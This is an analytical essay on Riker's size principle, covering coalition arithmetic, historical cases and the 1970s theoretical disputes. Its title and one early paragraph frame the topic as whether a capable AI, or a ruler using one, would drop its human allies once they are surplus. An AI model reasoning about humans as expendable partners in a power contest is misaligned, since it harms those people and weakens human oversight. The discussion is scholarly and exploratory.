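# Riker's size principle: why winning coalitions drop surplus partners, and whether a capable AI would drop its human allies

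## What the size principle says and what counts as a surplus partner

The size principle is a claim about how large a winning coalition will be. William Riker, an American political scientist, proposed it in his 1962 book *The Theory of Political Coalitions*. A coalition is a group that acts together to win something and divide it, such as parties that share out the ministries of a government or countries that fight a war together and split the territory. Riker held that winners dividing a fixed amount will want no more partners than they need to win, because each extra partner takes a share and adds nothing to the total.

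This contradicted Anthony Downs's 1957 account, in which politicians want office above all and so gather as many votes as they can. In their memoir *William Harrison Riker*, his colleagues Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001) attribute the difference to what the politicians want. Riker's politicians want control over what office lets them hand out, and every supporter has a claim on it. They attract votes by making promises, so votes beyond the number needed to win commit them to giving more away without gaining them anything.

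Writers in 2025 and 2026 have argued that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer human supporters. Under the size principle, could a capable AI make every human partner surplus? And do the many real coalitions that are larger than necessary weaken the principle's prediction that winners drop partners they can spare?

### One claim about games and one about politics

Riker stated the principle twice. The version about games covers zero-sum contests among three or more players, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The players are rational, have perfect information and can make side payments, which are transfers made to obtain or keep another player's cooperation. Under those conditions, Riker wrote, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". A winning coalition has enough votes, force or other weight to decide the outcome against everyone else. It is a minimum winning coalition if it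 would lose as soon as any one member left. Riker built the claim on the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

In the version about politics, Riker predicted that people in social situations resembling such games form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The prediction depends on what people believe they need, so a party leader who expects ten deputies to defect and recruits ten spare ones has acted as Riker predicted, even if nobody defects and the majority turns out to be ten larger than necessary.

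It also makes the prediction hard to test. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, a history of Riker's book, points out that a defender can attribute any oversized coalition to poor information, while a sceptic can attribute any coalition of exactly the right size to a motive other than the one Riker described. Riker got around this by looking at what leaders do when they can have no doubt that their coalition is larger than they need.

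### Five members and 100 units

Suppose five people together control something worth 100 units, and any three of them can decide who gets it. The 100 units are the spoils, meaning whatever the winners divide among themselves. A member's weight is how much they add towards the total a coalition needs to win, and here each person has a weight of one. That total, called the threshold, is three. If all five stay together and split the spoils evenly, each gets 20. If three of them leave out the other two and split evenly, each of the three gets 33.3.

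| Members in the coalition | Does it win? | Share of each member | Share of each person outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 20 | nobody is outside |
| 4 | yes | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 33.3 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 33.3 |

The gain from dropping a partner grows as the coalition shrinks. Going from five members to four adds 5 units to each remaining share, and going from four to three adds 8.3. (With S units split equally among k members, dropping one member adds S/(k(k−1)) to each remaining share.) By the same formula, going from three to two would add 16.7, but two members fall short of the threshold and would get nothing, so the coalition stops shrinking at three.

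This game is zero-sum when gains and losses are counted from the even split of 20. Three winners gain 13.3 each, 40 in all, and the two people left out lose 20 each, also 40. By this count, a coalition of all five gains nothing, since it has nobody outside to take from. Riker likewise treated a coalition of everybody as worthless to its members.

A surplus partner is a member whose departure would leave the coalition still winning. An oversized coalition has at least one. Every member of the coalition of five is surplus, but the coalition would lose if three of them left. Each member of a coalition of four is also surplus, because the other three would still win. If two leave, though, the remaining two lose, so the coalition can drop only one.

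The arithmetic doesn't determine which partner is surplus. Once one leaves, the three who remain become indispensable, and any of them could bring the coalition down by walking out. For the same reason, an AI that could do without any single one of its human allies might still be unable to do without all of them.

When members have unequal weights, a coalition can have no surplus partner and still be larger than the smallest winning coalition. If three parties hold four, three and two seats in a nine-seat parliament, and five seats are needed to win, any two parties can win together and neither can be spared. All three pairs are therefore minimum winning coalitions, but they hold seven, six and five seats, and only the five-seat pair is the smallest that wins. The two-seat party is as necessary to its partner as the four-seat party would be.

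Whether a coalition fits Riker's size principle can depend on whether its members are taken to be deputies or parties. Damgaard (1969), in *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments*, studied the parliamentary majorities behind Danish governments from 1901 to 1968. Counting deputies, he found majorities of exactly the minimum size in only four election periods after 1906, and majorities between one and nine seats too large in the rest. Counting parties, which in Denmark voted as blocks, he found that every one of those coalitions would have lost its majority if any party had left, so they all fit the principle on this count. In 1957, for example, the Liberals, Conservatives and Socialists could have made a majority of 89 seats, smaller than the one that formed, but the one that formed had no party to spare either. Damgaard preferred to count parties because he considered them the real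 actors. His choice fits the idea of a surplus partner, because what matters to a partner is whether the others can do without it, and a partner with few seats may be just as necessary as one with many.

### Forming small and shrinking after victory

The size principle contains two predictions. The first is that people form coalitions of the minimum size. The second is that people in a coalition larger than they need will shed members after they have won. Either could be true without the other. Cautious leaders might recruit too many partners and then drop some after winning, which would contradict the first prediction but support the second. Other leaders might form small coalitions out of habit, or because few partners were available, and keep everyone when a windfall made some of them unnecessary.

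Riker explicitly predicted that leaders would shed surplus partners. He doubted that small groups would behave as if a contest were zero-sum, so he gave up on laboratory tests and turned to cases in which leaders plainly had too many partners, as when nearly everybody had joined. If the principle describes behaviour, he wrote, such leaders should make "strenuous efforts to reduce their oversized coalition". If they don't, the principle is false. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, restates this as the rule that, above the minimum winning size, it is rational to expel some members so that the rest get the largest payoff. Whether a member facing expulsion could pay the others to let him stay became a separate dispute in the 1970s.

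For AI, the claim about shedding partners matters more, because the worry is about people who have already helped an AI, or a ruler equipped with one, to win and are then no longer needed. The number of allies recruited at the start does little to settle whether those people will be dropped.

We can test the claim about formation by counting the parties in a government on the day it takes office, but testing the claim about shedding requires a coalition that was too large and a record of what its leaders did next. Damgaard gives two examples from Denmark. The Reform-Liberal Party held about two thirds of the seats in the lower house from 1901, a majority it had won before it came to govern. Around 1904 and 1905 its leaders expelled a number of members, later known as the Radicals, and governed with the smallest majority that could win. In May 1945, after the German occupation, all the parties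 formed a government together. It broke up within about half a year and was replaced by a Liberal minority government, which had a majority of exactly the minimum size with the outside support of two other parties.

Both episodes fit Riker's prediction, but neither is strong evidence for the motive behind it. Damgaard gives his account of the expulsions without a historical study of why the leaders acted. He reports that members of the 1945 government disagreed on practically every major issue, so they might have split up without considering their shares of the spoils.

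*Dynamic Patronage Coalitions*, McMullen's study of African regimes after independence, treats forming a coalition and shedding partners as successive stages. A colonel plotting a coup does not know how many battalions he needs, and guessing too low may get him killed, so he recruits too many allies. Once in office, he and his closest partners may judge that they can manage with fewer, and they send the "excess" partner abroad as an ambassador. Since governments seldom abolish cabinet seats, they often give his seat to someone from a network closer to their own. A northern faction, for example, replaces a southern minister with another northerner. The cabinet stays the same size while the coalition behind it narrows, so counting ministers would miss the shrinkage.

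### What Riker assumed

In the five-person example, nobody can make the 100 units grow. If an extra partner could, the winners would have a reason to keep him. Three members with 33.3 units each would gain by admitting a fourth on equal terms if he raised the total above 133.3. The argument therefore depends most on the assumption that the spoils are fixed, which critics questioned at once. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, economists whose own book on voting rules also came out in 1962, thought contests of pure conflict were fairly rare in politics, because people consent to stay in a political community even when they lose particular decisions. Riker argued in defence that elections and votes do divide people into winners and losers, and that people sometimes treat a contest as pure conflict when it is not. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed the manuscript for Yale University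 Press, thought much of the analysis would hold without the assumption, since two sides can have sharply opposed interests even when the total is not constant.

The second assumption is that players can transfer what they win. Leaders use transfers to buy the partners they need, and the remaining partners must be able to take over the share of anyone they drop. If a partner's reward is a law or a peace that benefits everyone alike, dropping him frees nothing for the rest. Riker defined payments broadly. *Riker in the Tropics* (Leftwich and Laws, 2012) lists money, promises about policy or later decisions, flattery and love, and the threat of reprisal. Shubik objected to including threats, which he considered part of a player's strategy. The objection has some bearing on surplus partners, because an ally who stays out of fear may take no share of the winnings, so the others gain little by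 expelling him.

Riker also assumed that players are rational, meaning that they choose the larger payoff in money, power or success. He argued that institutions such as markets and elections reward people who do this, so their behavior shapes the result even if not everyone does it. The model does not account for a winner who keeps two old friends in a coalition of five and so receives 13.3 units less.

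Riker himself relaxed the last assumption, perfect information. He proposed that the less leaders know, the larger the coalitions they will seek, and the more often winning coalitions will exceed the minimum. Better information should therefore push coalitions towards the minimum. On this view, leaders include some partners only because they are unsure how many they need, and a better-informed leader would drop them.

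In a legislature, a coalition can easily count the partners it needs, because the rules fix the threshold and everyone knows them. Leftwich and Laws stress that Riker had such settings in mind, where the contestants accept the rules and the losers accept the result. His model even requires that no decision be so bad for the losers that they would rather leave the body than accept it. Outside such settings, a former partner may take soldiers with him when he joins the opposition, which both weakens the winners and strengthens their rivals.

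The minimum can also change. McMullen notes that a coalition with members to spare one year may fall below the minimum the next because of a natural disaster or a shift in world markets. His example is Burundi, where Michel Micombero took power in 1966 at the head of a coalition drawn from the whole Tutsi minority. After a failed coup by northern Tutsi in 1971, he removed northerners from every position of power, and by 1974 his support had narrowed to patrons from a single southern region, Bururi. A split then developed between two of the region's districts, and in 1976 young officers from both overthrew him. McMullen concludes that the Bururi patrons had been the minimum winning coalition at the time. That may well be right, but he can identify the minimum only because the regime fell, and Micombero had to decide whom to drop without that evidence.

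## 1944 to 1962: how Riker derived the principle and the cases he offered for it

Riker started from the theory of games with many players in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. In a zero-sum game between two people, each can work out the best result he can guarantee himself whatever the other does. With three or more players this no longer works, because some of them can join forces against the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore treated each possible coalition as a single player facing everyone outside it. A coalition's value is the total it can guarantee itself in that two-sided contest, and the characteristic function v gives the value v(S) of every possible coalition S. Whatever S gains the others lose, so the players outside S have a combined value of −v(S).

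These values have limits. Let n be the number of players, p the number in the coalition, and γ the amount a player loses when he stands alone against everybody else, with payoffs rescaled so that γ is the same for all. The p members could each stand alone, so together they never have to accept less than −pγ. The n − p people outside could do the same, so they never lose more than (n − p)γ, and the coalition can't gain more than that:

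−pγ ≤ v(S) ≤ (n − p)γ

In the example of five people sharing 100 units, with gains counted from the even split, γ is 20. Three winners can gain at most 40 in total and four can gain at most 20, and in both cases they gain the maximum. Each extra member lowers that maximum by γ because the winners can no longer take his share.

When the coalition includes all n players, the ceiling reaches zero, which is why Riker claims that a coalition of everybody is worthless. The claim depends on defining a coalition's value as what it can take from its opponents. Anything all the players could enjoy together, such as peace or a popular law, is already included in the zero point. The claim therefore holds in a zero-sum game, but it can mislead about a parliament or an alliance whose members agree because they all benefit.

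Von Neumann and Morgenstern also asked how partners would divide a coalition's total. They called a division an imputation if it gives every player at least what he would get alone and distributes exactly the total available. One imputation dominates another if some coalition is strong enough to enforce it and all of that coalition's members do better under it. A solution is a set of imputations in which none dominates another and which together dominate everything outside the set. In a three-player game where any pair gains 1 and a player alone loses 1, one solution consists of the three divisions in which two players get ½ each and the third loses 1. If one partner demands 0.6, the other, left with 0.4, can offer the outsider an equal split that makes them both better off.

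So the theory predicts how a winning pair will divide its winnings, but not which pair will win. Riker thought this made it of little use for studying politics. According to Damiani's *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, Riker criticized game theorists for dwelling on whether solutions exist and are fair instead of narrowing down which coalitions will form. He wanted a restriction that political scientists could check against the historical record, and he chose a limit on coalition size.

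### Winning instead of collecting votes

The idea of a coalition just large enough to win already existed in a 1954 paper by the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who measured a legislator's power by how often his vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle recount that Riker studied this paper while teaching at Lawrence College in Wisconsin and used it in two of his own papers in the late 1950s. He then wrote *The Theory of Political Coalitions* during a year's fellowship in California in 1960 and 1961, using the idea to predict the size of the whole coalition.

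To derive the principle, Riker had to decide what politicians want. Downs had assumed that parties maximise votes, so no majority is too large for them. Riker considered the idea that politicians maximise power, but rejected it because he found the notion ambiguous and unsupported by evidence. "What the rational political man wants, I believe, is to win," he wrote. If winning is the goal, a party with 51 of 101 seats has achieved it as fully as a party with 80.

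Riker also wanted a definition of rationality that evidence could contradict. In the standard textbook of the time, by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whatever a person chooses reveals what he prefers, so no choice can count as irrational. But a politician who aims to win can fail to act on that aim.

But wanting to win doesn't by itself favour small coalitions. A leader who cared about nothing else would be as happy with 80 seats as with 51. He prefers 51 only if he also cares how much he has left after his partners take their share. Riker introduced this second motive through the value of the coalition.

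### Three ways the total can change with size

Riker called a winning coalition "realizable" if its members have no better alternative immediately available. Rational players would abandon any other winning coalition, so it wouldn't last. He then sorted winning coalitions by whether, as they grow, their total value falls throughout, rises to a peak and then falls, or stays flat.

A game with seven equal players, any four of whom can win, shows the difference. In the invented figures below, a player left alone loses 10, so four winners can gain at most 30 in total, five at most 20, and six exactly 10. Each coalition divides its total equally.

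| Members | Falling: total | Falling: each | Peaked: total | Peaked: each | Flat: total | Flat: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.7 | 10 | 1.7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the winners can take everything each loser has to lose, their total winnings fall with each member added to the winning coalition. Suppose seven players each have 10 to lose and a majority wins. Five winners get 4 each. Any four of them can expel the fifth and take his 10 too, which raises their shares to 7.5. The four can't expel anyone else, since three would lose, so only the coalition of four is realizable.

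The winners' total is flat when, for example, the losing side pays a fixed tribute regardless of its size. Expelling a member brings in nothing extra, but it leaves fewer people to share the tribute. If five winners get 2 each, four of them can expel the fifth and get 2.5 each. Riker therefore concluded that the minimum is again the only realizable size. The motive to expel is weaker than in the falling case, where the expelled member also pays.

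The peaked total is a problem for the size principle. It applies when a bare majority is too weak to take all that the losers could lose. Adding a fifth member strengthens the coalition, raising the total from 12 to 20 and each share from 3 to 4. Riker concluded that sizes beyond the peak are out of equilibrium, so a coalition of six would shrink. But it would shrink to five, one more than it needs to win. This result fits the size principle only if the minimum is redefined as the size at which another member would no longer add enough to cover his share.

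The p members of a coalition gain from admitting one more only if he raises the total by more than a fraction 1/p, so a larger total does not always justify another member. The threshold is 25 per cent for a coalition of four and about 2 per cent for a coalition of 51. In a large body, a partner who is unnecessary for winning can therefore still be worth his share if he makes the winners slightly more effective.

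### Where the proof is weak

Riker made this argument mostly in words. Its weak step is from "four of the five would do better without the fifth" to "the coalition of five won't last". In 1971 the political scientist Robert Butterworth objected that the fifth member could pay the others to let him stay. A proof within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would have had to deal with such offers, because dominance compares every division that the players could agree on. Riker borrowed their characteristic function but did not tie his conclusion to their solution. According to Damiani, this is why his proof is not really general.

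Two game theorists read the manuscript in the summer of 1961 and disagreed about publishing it. Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press against publication, writing that even the outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps" and suggesting that Riker work with a real game theorist. Shubik, reading for Yale, thought the discussion of minimum winning coalitions would be "too verbal" for some readers but recommended the book because he valued the idea of applying game theory to politics. His four-page report contains little technical checking, so his approval is not much evidence that the proof works. No game theorist reviewed the published book. James Robinson, a scholar of international politics who wrote the fullest review, sensed that the mathematics was imprecise but admitted that he wasn't competent to judge it. Riker offered a new and simpler proof in 1966.

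### The information effect: 101 players

To show why poorly informed leaders recruit more partners than they need, Riker imagined a body of 101 members in which 51 can win. Two blocs, S and T, have 48 loyal members each. Five members, A to E, belong to neither, and each bloc needs three of them. The blocs recruit by promising payments, which a recruit collects only if his bloc wins. S has more money than T. Neither bloc's leaders can see what the five are doing. They have to choose whether to make offers to exactly three of them or to four or five.

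If every offer brought in a recruit, three would be enough and a fourth would waste money. Riker argued that leaders who can't count on acceptance no longer have a reason to prefer three. He gave no figures, but suppose each member who receives an offer accepts with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With three offers, the bloc wins only if all three accept, which happens 51 per cent of the time. Four offers raise the chance of winning to 82 per cent, and five raise it to 94 per cent. With five offers, four or five people accept in 74 per cent of cases, so a leader who has calculated correctly will usually hold 52 or 53 votes, more than the bloc needs.

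Poor information produces the largest surplus when partners are cheap. With the same probabilities and a prize of 100, the leader does best to approach all five if each recruit costs less than 12, four if each costs between 12 and 23, and three if each costs more than 23.

Damiani objects that Riker never explains why a leader wouldn't make better offers to three people instead of approaching more. Doing so would sometimes cost less. With the figures above, though, the better offers would have to raise each person's probability of accepting from 0.8 to 0.98 to match the chance of winning with five ordinary offers.

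Once the votes are counted, a leader knows that he has, say, 53 supporters and needs 51. He recruited the extra two out of caution, but now only his promise to pay them gives him a reason to keep them. That changes if he expects to need votes again next month and can't predict those either. How quickly a coalition built out of caution should shrink therefore depends on whether the contest is over.

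Riker used the information effect to reinterpret two familiar ideas about elections. The political scientist V.O. Key had used the term "critical elections" for those in which voters become unusually involved and form new alignments. Riker suggested that leaders know less than usual about their support at such times, and so build larger coalitions. Downs had argued that both parties in a two-party system may gain by being vague about their policies. This is a problem for a theory of rational voters, because vagueness makes it hard for them to choose rationally. Riker replied that a party seeking only enough votes to win has reason to be vague only on issues where it doesn't know what the voters concerned want.

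### American parties that lost their opponents

Riker found three cases in American party politics in which one side had come to include nearly everybody, so its leaders must have known they had support to spare. He asked whether that side then shrank.

The Federalist Party virtually disappeared after the War of 1812, leaving nearly every American politician in the Democratic-Republican Party. In Riker's account, the party broke up between 1816 and 1828 into groups that could block one another but could not win. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he took over "a relatively valueless coalition to which nearly everybody claimed to belong". He expelled some of its members and picked fights with those who opposed him. Riker thought these expulsions and fights were the decisive steps in the revival of two-party politics, though historians had treated some of them as trivial or embarrassing.

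Riker also analysed the presidential election of 1824. No candidate won a majority, so early in 1825 the House of Representatives had to choose, with one vote for each of the 24 states and 13 needed to win. Riker treated the four candidates as leaders of small coalitions. He first gave Jackson 11 states, John Quincy Adams 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 3 each, so Adams needed both Crawford and Clay to reach 13. By the next stage of Riker's analysis, Adams had 9 states, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. Adams now needed only one of the two, and the other would have been surplus. Clay could no longer be elected himself, because the House voted on only three candidates, and he joined Adams. Their alliance had exactly 13 states, and Clay became secretary of state.

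The numbers fit the size principle almost exactly. However, Riker admitted that local, institutional or personal reasons could also explain each of the main moves. Clay was hostile to Jackson, so he might have chosen Adams regardless of the numbers. The size principle best explains Crawford's absence from the alliance, because he was also hostile to Jackson, and hostility alone would have brought all three men together.

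Riker's second American case is the 1850s, when the Whig Party collapsed, the Democrats fragmented into groups that could only block one another, and the Republican Party emerged. His third is the end of Reconstruction, the period of rebuilding after the Civil War. The Republicans were again close to a coalition of everybody, and had in practice divided into separate state and local coalitions.

In all three cases a party's strongest opponent had disappeared and the dominant party split. But a party can split because its members disagree on policy, without a leader pushing out surplus partners to enlarge his own share. Jackson's expulsions are the kind of effort Riker predicted, but the Democrats of the 1850s divided over slavery.

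Riker saw no conflict between these explanations. He did not claim that nineteenth-century politicians knew the size principle, only that it describes what they did. As he imagined their reasoning, a party with an overwhelming majority contains so many opposed interests that it can't satisfy any of them, so its leaders decide to satisfy one and let those who take offence go. He added that this is why a coalition of everybody is worthless. But the explanations differ on who is at risk. If leaders drop partners for taking a share, every surplus partner is in danger, but if they drop partners for having conflicting demands, a surplus partner who wants the same things as the leader can stay.

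Riker concentrated on near-unanimous coalitions that did shrink, so his cases show that the process he described can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. A search for leaders who kept partners they knew they could spare would have to list the parties that came close to unanimity, including any that stayed that way, and count how many shrank. Even in his best case, the Democratic-Republicans went a dozen years before Jackson started to reduce their numbers, which is odd if every surplus partner leaves the others with less.

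### Allies without an enemy

Riker chose his war cases differently. He took the great total wars of modern history and asked whether the victors fell out afterwards, so he did not select the cases by their outcome. He expected the victors to fall out because total victory removes the losers and so turns a winning coalition, probably a minimal one, into a coalition of everybody, which is worth nothing to its members.

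Suppose three allies have strengths of 40, 35 and 30, and their enemy has 75. The allies must outweigh the enemy to win, and they need all three members to do it, because together they have 105 but no two have more than 75. Once the enemy surrenders and disarms, any two allies outweigh the third, so each has become surplus, although none has grown weaker or broken an agreement. The threshold for winning a war is the enemy's strength, so it disappears with victory, whereas a parliament's rules keep the threshold at half the seats whatever happens to the opposition.

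To predict a quarrel, Riker also had to assume that the zero-sum habits of thought victors acquire in fighting persist for some time, so that each victor still looks for someone to take from. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee a quarrel, because the three allies may find that peace among all of them is worth more than anything two could seize from the third.

Riker concluded from the diplomacy that followed the wars against Napoleon and the two world wars that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory." Davis re-examined the same settlements in *Victims of Success?*, a report for a NATO research fellowship. His main target was balance-of-power theory, which also predicts that victors fall out. He concluded that only the alliance of 1945 fits the prediction, and only in part.

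Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain defeated Napoleon in 1815. They renewed their alliance that November and admitted France in 1818, enlarging a coalition that was already larger than they needed. They also passed up most of the available spoils. Some of the German states wanted large annexations, but the settlement left France with its borders of 1790. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, argued that dismembering France would provoke it without any assurance that the allies would stand together when it recovered. The four powers wanted a Europe without another general war, and France could share in that without leaving less for anyone else. This is strong evidence against Riker's reading of the case, and it suggests that the zero-sum assumption is the part that failed.

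The alliance of 1918 is harder to classify. Russia had left after its revolution, before the victory. Britain and France then quarrelled over how much Germany should pay in reparations, and in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial region, to force payment. Britain did nothing to oppose them, which Davis takes as a sign that the British were not seriously afraid of French gains. In 1925 Britain and France signed the Locarno treaties with Germany. They had disagreed about how to make Europe safe from Germany, but neither had sought an ally against the other.

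After 1945 the victors did divide into hostile camps, but the way they divided doesn't match a quarrel over shares. The United States had agreed to Soviet territorial gains, and the allies carried out the division of Germany. According to Davis, the break came because Stalin refused to allow free elections in Eastern Europe and insisted on communist governments there. Davis doubts there would have been a Cold War if the Soviet Union had been an established liberal democracy, though nobody can check that. Britain's choice is more concrete evidence. By Riker's arithmetic, the smallest winning pair is the two weaker powers, provided that together they outweigh the strongest. Britain instead sided with the strongest, the United States, and lost its empire in the process.

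The international relations scholar Robert Jervis gives dates that fit Riker's argument better. He counts only three periods in modern history when the major powers managed their relations jointly: 1815 to 1854, 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. The last two lasted about a year each, and the first was at its strongest only until 1822. Still, all three followed the victories that Riker studied. The victors' cooperation faded quickly compared with their wartime unity, but any such cooperation was exceptional compared with how great powers usually behave. Riker's conclusion depends on the first comparison, and he gave no reason for preferring it.

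Richard Fagen, one of the book's most favourable reviewers, thought in 1963 that the zero-sum condition suited legislatures better than international politics. In a legislature, the opposition keeps its seats after losing a vote, so the winners still need a majority the next day.

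## 1971 to 1976: can a surplus partner pay to stay?

Robert Butterworth, who disputed Riker's proof in 1971, used a game in which two people left out of the winning coalition can save something by cooperating. Suppose five people share 100 units, and two outsiders keep 10 between them if they work together, while a lone outsider keeps nothing. Three winners then get 90 units instead of 100, which is 30 more than their even shares add up to. Four winners still gain 20 in total, and all five together still gain nothing. These are the totals in Butterworth's example, as Damiani describes it. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with the even split of 20.

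| Division | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four share equally, E is outside | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| Three share equally, D and E are outside | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| D stays and pays A, B and C 6 each | 11 | 11 | 11 | −13 | −20 |

A, B and C can raise their gains from 5 to 10 each by expelling D, so Riker would expect them to do it. D would then lose 15 instead of gaining 5. If he pays each of the others 6 to let him stay, they gain 11 each and he loses 13. All four prefer this to his expulsion, so the coalition stays at four members, one more than it needs. Any payment of more than 5 and less than 6.67 to each of the three would have the same effect.

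The extra money comes from E. If A, B and C expel D, he and E cooperate, and E loses 15. If D stays, E stands alone and loses 20. The four members can divide the difference of 5, and in Butterworth's figures A, B and C together get 3 and D gets 2 in return for not helping E.

Butterworth reached the same conclusion for Riker's case of a fixed total. In the seven-player game with a tribute of 10, a fifth winner pays a third of the tribute, about 3.3, if the other four expel him. If he stays, gives up his share and pays them 1 unit, the four divide 11 and get 2.75 each, more than the 2.5 they would get without him. He can stay for a smaller payment than in the five-player game because the others gain no extra tribute by expelling him.

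Butterworth proposed replacing the size principle with a limit on how many players can gain. In his five-player game, no more than three do, but their coalition can be larger. He thought this explained all of Riker's examples and also why some winning coalitions include members who lose by belonging. Under this rule, a surplus partner can stay in the coalition and still lose. D remains a member, but his holding falls from 25 units to 7, a loss that a count of members would not show.

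### Riker's reply

Riker answered in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, in *Comment on Butterworth* (1971). He objected that a division of 11, 11, 11 and −13 gives A, B and C a total of 33, when three players are worth 30 under the rules of the game.

The objection fails as a matter of accounting. The 30 is what A, B and C can secure when D and E work together against them, but D is now on their side. They collect 20 from E and 13 from D, or 33 in total, and no rule forbids D from paying. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, read Riker more generously, crediting him with nearly noticing the tension in a coalition that receives more than it is objectively worth.

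A, B and C can get more than 30 only if D and E together lose more than 30, and D and E can keep their joint loss to 30 by cooperating. E can therefore invite D to leave on terms that cost D 12 and E 18, which is better for both than the 13 and 20 they lose in Butterworth's division. Had D paid A, B and C exactly 5 each, he would have lost 10 and E 20, and E could not have offered him a smaller loss without losing more than 20. But then A, B and C would have gained 10 each, the same as without D, and would have had no reason to keep him.

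E's offer doesn't settle the matter either. Once D has left, E is losing 18 and can take D's place by paying each winner 6. This reduces E's loss to 13 and leaves D alone with a loss of 20. D can then make E the same offer that E made him. The coalition alternates between three and four members, and nothing in the rules of the game makes it stop at either size.

### Shepsle's objections and counterobjections

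Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that neither Riker's argument nor Butterworth's rested on a theory of stable divisions, and without one it makes little sense to ask which size of coalition is stable. He first tried von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution. One such solution for Butterworth's game consists of divisions in which A, B and C gain 10 each while D and E share a loss of 30, each losing between 10 and 20.

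This set excludes Butterworth's division but doesn't determine the size of the coalition. If D loses 10 and E loses 20, the coalition could be A, B and C, with or without D, since 10 + 10 + 10 − 10 equals the 20 that four players are worth. If D and E each lose more than 10, any coalition of three or four that included either of them would receive less than 20, so only A, B and C fit. The size principle therefore depends on whether one loser ends up with the smallest possible loss. Shepsle thought that unlikely. In a rejoinder to Butterworth, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), he argued that no loser would willingly let his partner keep all the gains from their cooperation.

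To choose among the divisions, Shepsle borrowed from the bargaining set, a theory that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published in 1964. A player objects to another by proposing a coalition without him, in which the objector would do better and nobody would do worse. The target counters by proposing a coalition without the objector that leaves its members no worse off than they are now and gives anyone the objector approached at least what the objector offered. A division is stable if every objection can be countered.

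Suppose A, B and C gain 10 each, D loses 10 and E loses 20. E can object to D by offering A and B 12 each in a new coalition of three, which leaves E with 6. D can answer by offering A the same 12 and C his present 10, which leaves D with 8. E's objection therefore doesn't upset the division, though others might. E can make generous offers because, as Shepsle pointed out in the rejoinder, he has 30 points to bargain with, the 20 he would otherwise lose plus the 10 he would get as an equal member of a new winning coalition.

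Shepsle concluded that only one kind of division in the solution passes this test, with three winners sharing the gains equally and two losers sharing the losses equally. He examined only the five-player game and didn't claim to have proved the size principle. He thought some forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum "but fail to keep them at that point". He expected minimum winning coalitions in all but extreme cases, given further assumptions about what the players intend and can do.

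### No subgroup may do better alone

Richard McKelvey, another student of Riker's, and Richard Smith identified two technical faults in Shepsle's argument. Their 1975 paper was never published, but Damiani describes it. Shepsle had treated the bargaining set as part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, which is correct only under certain conditions. He had also let players object to people outside their own coalition, but Aumann and Maschler allow objections only between partners.

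The second fault matters a good deal, because without the restriction even the equal division can be attacked. E, who is losing 15, can offer B and D 22 each and lose only 14 himself. A's best reply is a coalition with C, who wants 10, and either B or D, who now wants 22, which would leave A losing 2 instead of gaining 10. With the restriction, the equal division is safe because partners have equal shares, so whatever coalition one of them proposes, the other can propose the same coalition with himself in the objector's place.

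McKelvey and Smith nevertheless thought that Shepsle was basically right, and they derived the size principle from a simpler condition. In a coalition that lasts, no subgroup may receive less than it could secure alone. In symbols, if x is the division, every subgroup T of the coalition must satisfy

∑ xᵢ ≥ v(T), summed over the members i of T.

The four-member coalition with equal shares fails, because any three of its members together receive 15 and could secure 30 without the fourth. Under Butterworth's division, A, B and C together receive 33, so they have no reason to drop D. But A, B and D together receive only 11 + 11 − 13 = 9. They could leave C out and share 30, for example 13 each for A and B and 4 for D. So the coalition does shrink, but it may drop one of the members who took the payment.

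No other division among four would pass. A coalition of four contains four groups of three, and each group would have to receive at least 30, for a total of 120. But each member belongs to three of the groups, so the groups' receipts add up to only three times the coalition's 20, or 60.

McKelvey and Smith proved two general results with this condition. One covers symmetric games, in which a coalition's value depends only on its size. If a player who joins a minimum winning coalition adds less than the average share of its members, any winning coalition that meets the condition is minimal. This result applies to Butterworth's game and the fixed tribute. It doesn't apply to Riker's case of a total that rises to a peak, because the fifth winner in the seven-player example added more than the average share. In that example, a coalition of five with 4 each meets the condition, because any four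 of them together receive 16 and could secure only 12 on their own.

The other result concerns simple games, in which a winning coalition has 1 to divide and every other coalition has 0. A coalition that meets the condition is either minimal or includes members who would do just as well outside it. Suppose one member is indispensable and needs either of two others to win. If all three form a coalition, the indispensable member and either partner could secure the whole 1 by themselves, so the condition leaves the other partner 0. This is true of both partners, so they can stay in the coalition only by accepting 0, and the indispensable member gets the whole 1.

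The theorems are sound, but their conclusion comes mostly from the condition they assume. Shepsle had mentioned this condition in a footnote in 1974 but chose a weaker one, and in the rejoinder he acknowledged McKelvey's point that the size principle follows immediately from the stronger version. Aumann and Maschler had used the stronger condition in their early work, reasoning that a coalition will not form if some of its members could get more by forming another. Theorists later relaxed it. The condition also applies only to people already in the coalition. It rules out the coalition of four that D would create by buying his way in, but the coalition of A, B and C meets the condition even though an outsider like D could still tempt them with an offer.

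Riker (1977) adopted the same framework in a published letter, *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, where he cited Aumann and Maschler's theory and thanked Smith for pointing out its relevance.

### When the losers gain nothing by combining

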